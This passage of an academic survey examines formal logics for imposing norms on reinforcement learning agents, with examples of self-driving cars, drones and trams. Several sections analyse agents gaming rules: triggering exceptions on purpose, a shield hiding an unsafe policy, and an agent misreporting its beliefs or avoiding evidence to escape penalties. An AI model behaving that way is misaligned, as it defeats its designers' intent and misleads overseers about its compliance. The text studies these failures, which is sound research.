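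In this notation, a ban on lying could be written as F(says p | believes ¬p). The stricter F(says p | ¬believes p) would also forbid statements on which the speaker has no opinion. Neither formula covers the intention to deceive, because the logic has no operator for intentions. It also has no operator for time, so it can't replace the automaton in a rule that depends on both beliefs and earlier events.

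Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car should move right to let the vehicle pass, but must not if there is a cyclist on that side. The car doesn't know whether there is one. The prohibition F(moves right | believes cyclist) doesn't apply, since the car has no such belief, but F(moves right | considers a cyclist possible) does apply and forbids the move.

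Suppose instead that the norms refer to the facts. Failing to make way has a weight of 1, and moving into a cyclist's path has a weight of 2. The agent chooses the action with the smallest total weight of violations.

| | Move right | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|
| There is no cyclist | 0 | 1 |
| There is a cyclist | 2 | 1 |
| The car can't tell, and assumes the worst | 2 | 1 |

The car stays in its lane whether or not there is a cyclist. If there is none, it has still broken the norm about emergency vehicles, even though it made the best choice it could given its beliefs. This result depends on assuming the worst case. If the car assigned a probability of only 10% to there being a cyclist and used averages, moving right would have an expected weight of 0.2, and the car would move. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averages because the logic doesn't assign probabilities to the possibilities.

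Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives agree if the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs and to things it controls or has a definite belief about, and if its beliefs about the facts are true. In the rewritten example, the car has to move right only if it both believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. Staying in its lane then breaks no norm from either perspective. Under these conditions, the choice can be translated into a weighted SAT problem, for which solvers already exist. The authors have not yet implemented the translation.

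Under the rewritten norms, a car that never checks its mirror can never rule out a cyclist, so it never has to make way for an ambulance. The weaker ban forbids moving right only if the car *believes* there is a cyclist, so a car that never looks may always move right. Both versions also need a duty to look. The logic can't make a belief obligatory, but a designer can require the car to look whenever it is unsure.

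### Obligations about risk

The rule "Avoid the playground in at least 75% of runs" applies to a policy, because once the policy is fixed, every run has a definite probability. No single run can break the rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as P≥0.75[¬◇playground] in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities.

They place such formulas inside a deontic logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism. In their version for policies, an agent ought to ensure something if every reward-maximising policy ensures it. This is an odd basis for a prohibition, because if the highest-reward route crosses the playground, the agent has no obligation to avoid it. Designers can, however, use the logic to check whether their reward function gives the agent the obligations they wanted. The program finds the best policy, deletes all other actions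 and calculates whether what remains satisfies the formula. This took about 25 seconds for a pole-balancing task with 50,000 states.

If the answer is no, a second algorithm changes the policy and leaves the rewards alone. The test case is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in one of the other directions. The drone receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. Its best policy, worth 142 points on average, usually crosses the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of changing it:

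- *Mixing.* They blended the best-paid policy with the safest one in 100 steps. Among the blends that met the 75% requirement, the safest policy itself earned the most.
- *Averaging.* Each update went halfway between the direction that raised the reward fastest and the direction that raised safety fastest. The drone avoided the playground almost every time, but its reward fell to just under 110.
- *Alternating.* The updates raised safety whenever it was below 75%, and raised the reward otherwise. The probability of avoiding the playground settled around 75%, and the reward was almost 120.

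The alternating method did best because it took all the risk it was permitted. Its drone flies over the playground in about a quarter of its runs because that saves time. A threshold written this way lets the agent take the permitted risk for any reason, however trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect what the people affected will accept.

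Another of their experiments shows good conduct concealing a bad policy. In 24 random grids, the agent needed a more than 75% chance of avoiding coins, although coins carried a reward. A shield blocked forbidden moves during training. When the agent learned only from rewards, it kept the rule throughout, but a trace of its actions would not have revealed that its average chance of keeping the rule without the shield would have been below 20%. Agents trained with the alternating method came much closer to the requirement, but their average chance levelled off slightly below it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that designers could remove the shield after this training to save computation, which seems premature given these figures.

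Rules about risk may also need memory. In one variant, the drone may cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where inspectors examine its cargo. The policies in the experiment depend only on the drone's position, so the drone couldn't switch to the short route after the inspection, and going to the checkpoint earned less than 40 points. A two-state automaton would have let the drone switch. The formula is also weaker than the rule in words. It requires a 90% chance of visiting the checkpoint only if the chance of crossing the playground is at least 75%. A drone that crossed in 74% of runs would need no inspection, and the formula doesn't require the inspection to come first.

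*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a simpler search. It starts with a policy that satisfies the rule and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it considers only actions whose chance of success meets the threshold, and switches if one of them increases the reward. It stops when no single switch helps, so it may miss the best permitted policy, since reaching that might require two switches at once. In a six-state test with a hazard to avoid, the search stopped too early. Adding random switches helped, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

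Makarova and Abbas claim that every intermediate policy satisfies the rule, but their test does not guarantee this. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with probability 0.9 and is then certain to succeed, and the threshold is 0.85. Another action at the junction earns more reward but succeeds with probability 0.86. It passes the test because 0.86 exceeds 0.85, yet the chance of success from the start drops to 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 0.77, below the threshold. The hospital robot's shield had a similar flaw, because it did not account for the risks that the robot had already taken.

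Their paper also discusses the logic's utilitarian basis. In principle, an ethical obligation corresponds to a second, unwritten reward function that a compliant agent maximises. But a designer would already need a statement of the obligation to decide which runs that function should reward. Makarova and Abbas recognise this circularity and work with the stated obligation directly. They leave open whether anyone can turn such constraints into rewards, as reward machines do for rules about single runs.

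### Agents that create their own exceptions

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed outside. Alcaraz (2026) uses this example in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* to introduce *norm avoidance*, in which an agent follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. A neighbour who had always wanted a dog does nothing wrong by walking it, but the trace may be the same in both cases, as with the two pilots.

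Learning agents have an incentive to avoid norms in this way. In one version of vegan Pac-Man, the agent is allowed to eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts. An agent can also prevent a duty from arising, as Pac-Man may have done when it kept its score below the deadline.

Alcaraz's clearest example is a tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is late. It earns more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers and then speeding to make up the time. If the labels record only *late* and *speeds*, this tram gets the same labels as one delayed by a fallen tree.

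His remedy depends on who made the norm inapplicable. He holds an agent responsible if another available action would have been less likely to lead to the exception. Using an exception is then acceptable in two situations:

- Something outside the agent's control triggered it, and no fully compliant route leads to the goal.
- The agent triggered it on a compliant route to another of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

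(His formal definition seems to require both at once, but his examples treat either as sufficient.)

Alcaraz turns this into three strict rankings. The simplest, *Lex*, first minimises outright violations, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent brought about itself, and puts the reward last. *Lex-C* adds two criteria before the reward: reaching as many goals as possible and using as few exceptions of any kind as possible. *Lex-O* also excuses an exception that the agent triggered while legitimately pursuing another goal.

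He tested them on six small environments without chance events. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all of them. All three rankings made the tram leave on time. When an obstacle blocked a car's road, Lex drove on the pavement even though there was a detour, because the car hadn't caused the blockage. Lex-C and Lex-O took the detour.

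Lex-C and Lex-O differed only on an energy grid, where an agent may buy from the national supply if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. Both give some of their share to their neighbours, which leaves them short and so allows them to buy. Lex-O then buys cheap energy to store, but Lex-C does not. Alcaraz considers Lex-O's behaviour correct, because helping the neighbours was a goal in its own right, and recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

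An agent that shared only to qualify for the purchase would behave the same way. Alcaraz says that artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions, but a learner's training can favour sharing because of the profit that follows, whether or not that counts as an insincere intention. He leaves intentions to future work, along with agents that cooperate to trigger exceptions for each other.

### Recording beliefs, plans and risks as labels

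A defender of automata can reply that these cases show only that there were too few labels. With a label *believes false*, the ban on lying is □¬(says ∧ believes_false), which a two-state automaton can track. Automata can track the other three prohibitions in the same way, with labels such as *harm is a means*, *would lend to a man* and *risk above 1%*. Alcaraz's method already does this in part, since the agent uses one bit per norm to remember whether it was responsible for each exception.

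The reply is correct about automata, but some of these labels don't fit the product process, where a label may depend only on the current step. A belief meets this requirement if the agent's beliefs are part of the state, and so does the chance that a container will open on this flight. The label *would lend to a man* doesn't meet it, because it depends on what the agent's policy does in a different state. Suppose the lending program is penalized for refusing a woman whom it would have accepted as a man. If it later learns to refuse men as well, the penalty disappears, although nothing about her case has changed. The reward then depends on the policy, and the equations behind Q-learning no longer apply. The risk of a whole journey has the same problem, because it depends on the drone's later choices.

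One solution is to make the agent commit to a plan first and store the plan in the state. The bank would declare a lending rule, and an automaton would check each decision against it. If applicants differ only in sex and in whether they earn more than 35,000, there are four kinds of applicant and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. With 30 yes/no facts about each applicant, there are 2^(2^30) rules, the same kind of growth as in the ban on reusing codes. The alternative is to evaluate whole policies, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do.

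The designer also has to decide when each label applies. If a planner stores probabilities, the designer can read them, but must still decide whether a seller that thinks it 60% likely that the car has crashed counts as believing it. In a neural network trained only on rewards, it may be unclear which numbers represent a belief. The risk label depends on an estimate, and with as few observations as the hospital robot had, the true risk could be on either side of the limit.

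Errors in these labels may also favour the agent. If the seller's program reports its own beliefs, a penalty for *believes false* gives it an incentive to misreport them. Even if its reports are always accurate, the program can avoid the penalty by never opening the car's service record. Methods for learning from noisy labels treat mistakes as sensor errors, so they would not correct for an agent that benefits from those mistakes.

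### Rule-following as thin deontology

Even with perfect labels, an automaton only checks whether an agent follows rules. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, accepts that rule-following is "a rather thin version" of deontology. In Kant's ethics, agents find the moral law through their own reason and obey it for its own sake. A machine that follows rules does neither, and its designer chooses the rules. If anyone acts for the sake of the moral law, it is the designer, by building a machine that obeys those rules.

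Bench-Capon considers it good enough for a machine to behave in a way that would count as ethical in a human being. He excludes anything that depends on mental states or motives, because people need machines that behave acceptably now, and machines with moral motives may be a long way off.

For many prohibitions this is a reasonable position. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. Kant thinks this action has no moral worth, but the shopkeeper hasn't overcharged anybody. A machine without motives that charged the same prices would protect customers from overcharging just as well.

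Lying is different because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. If designers exclude mental states, they can ban false statements but not lies, and the machine will count an honest mistake as a violation. Intended harm raises the same problem if the doctrine of double effect is correct, because the rule then depends on what the agent intends. Excluding mental states therefore changes what these two rules forbid, in addition to removing the basis for moral credit for obeying a rule.

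Bench-Capon raises another difficulty, which also affects rules about outward behaviour. Lawmakers cannot foresee every exception, so they use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave the courts to apply them case by case. An automaton for "do not search a home without reasonable cause" needs only two states, but it must receive a yes or no for *reasonable cause* at the moment of the search. A court may take months to decide this, and another court may reverse the decision on appeal.
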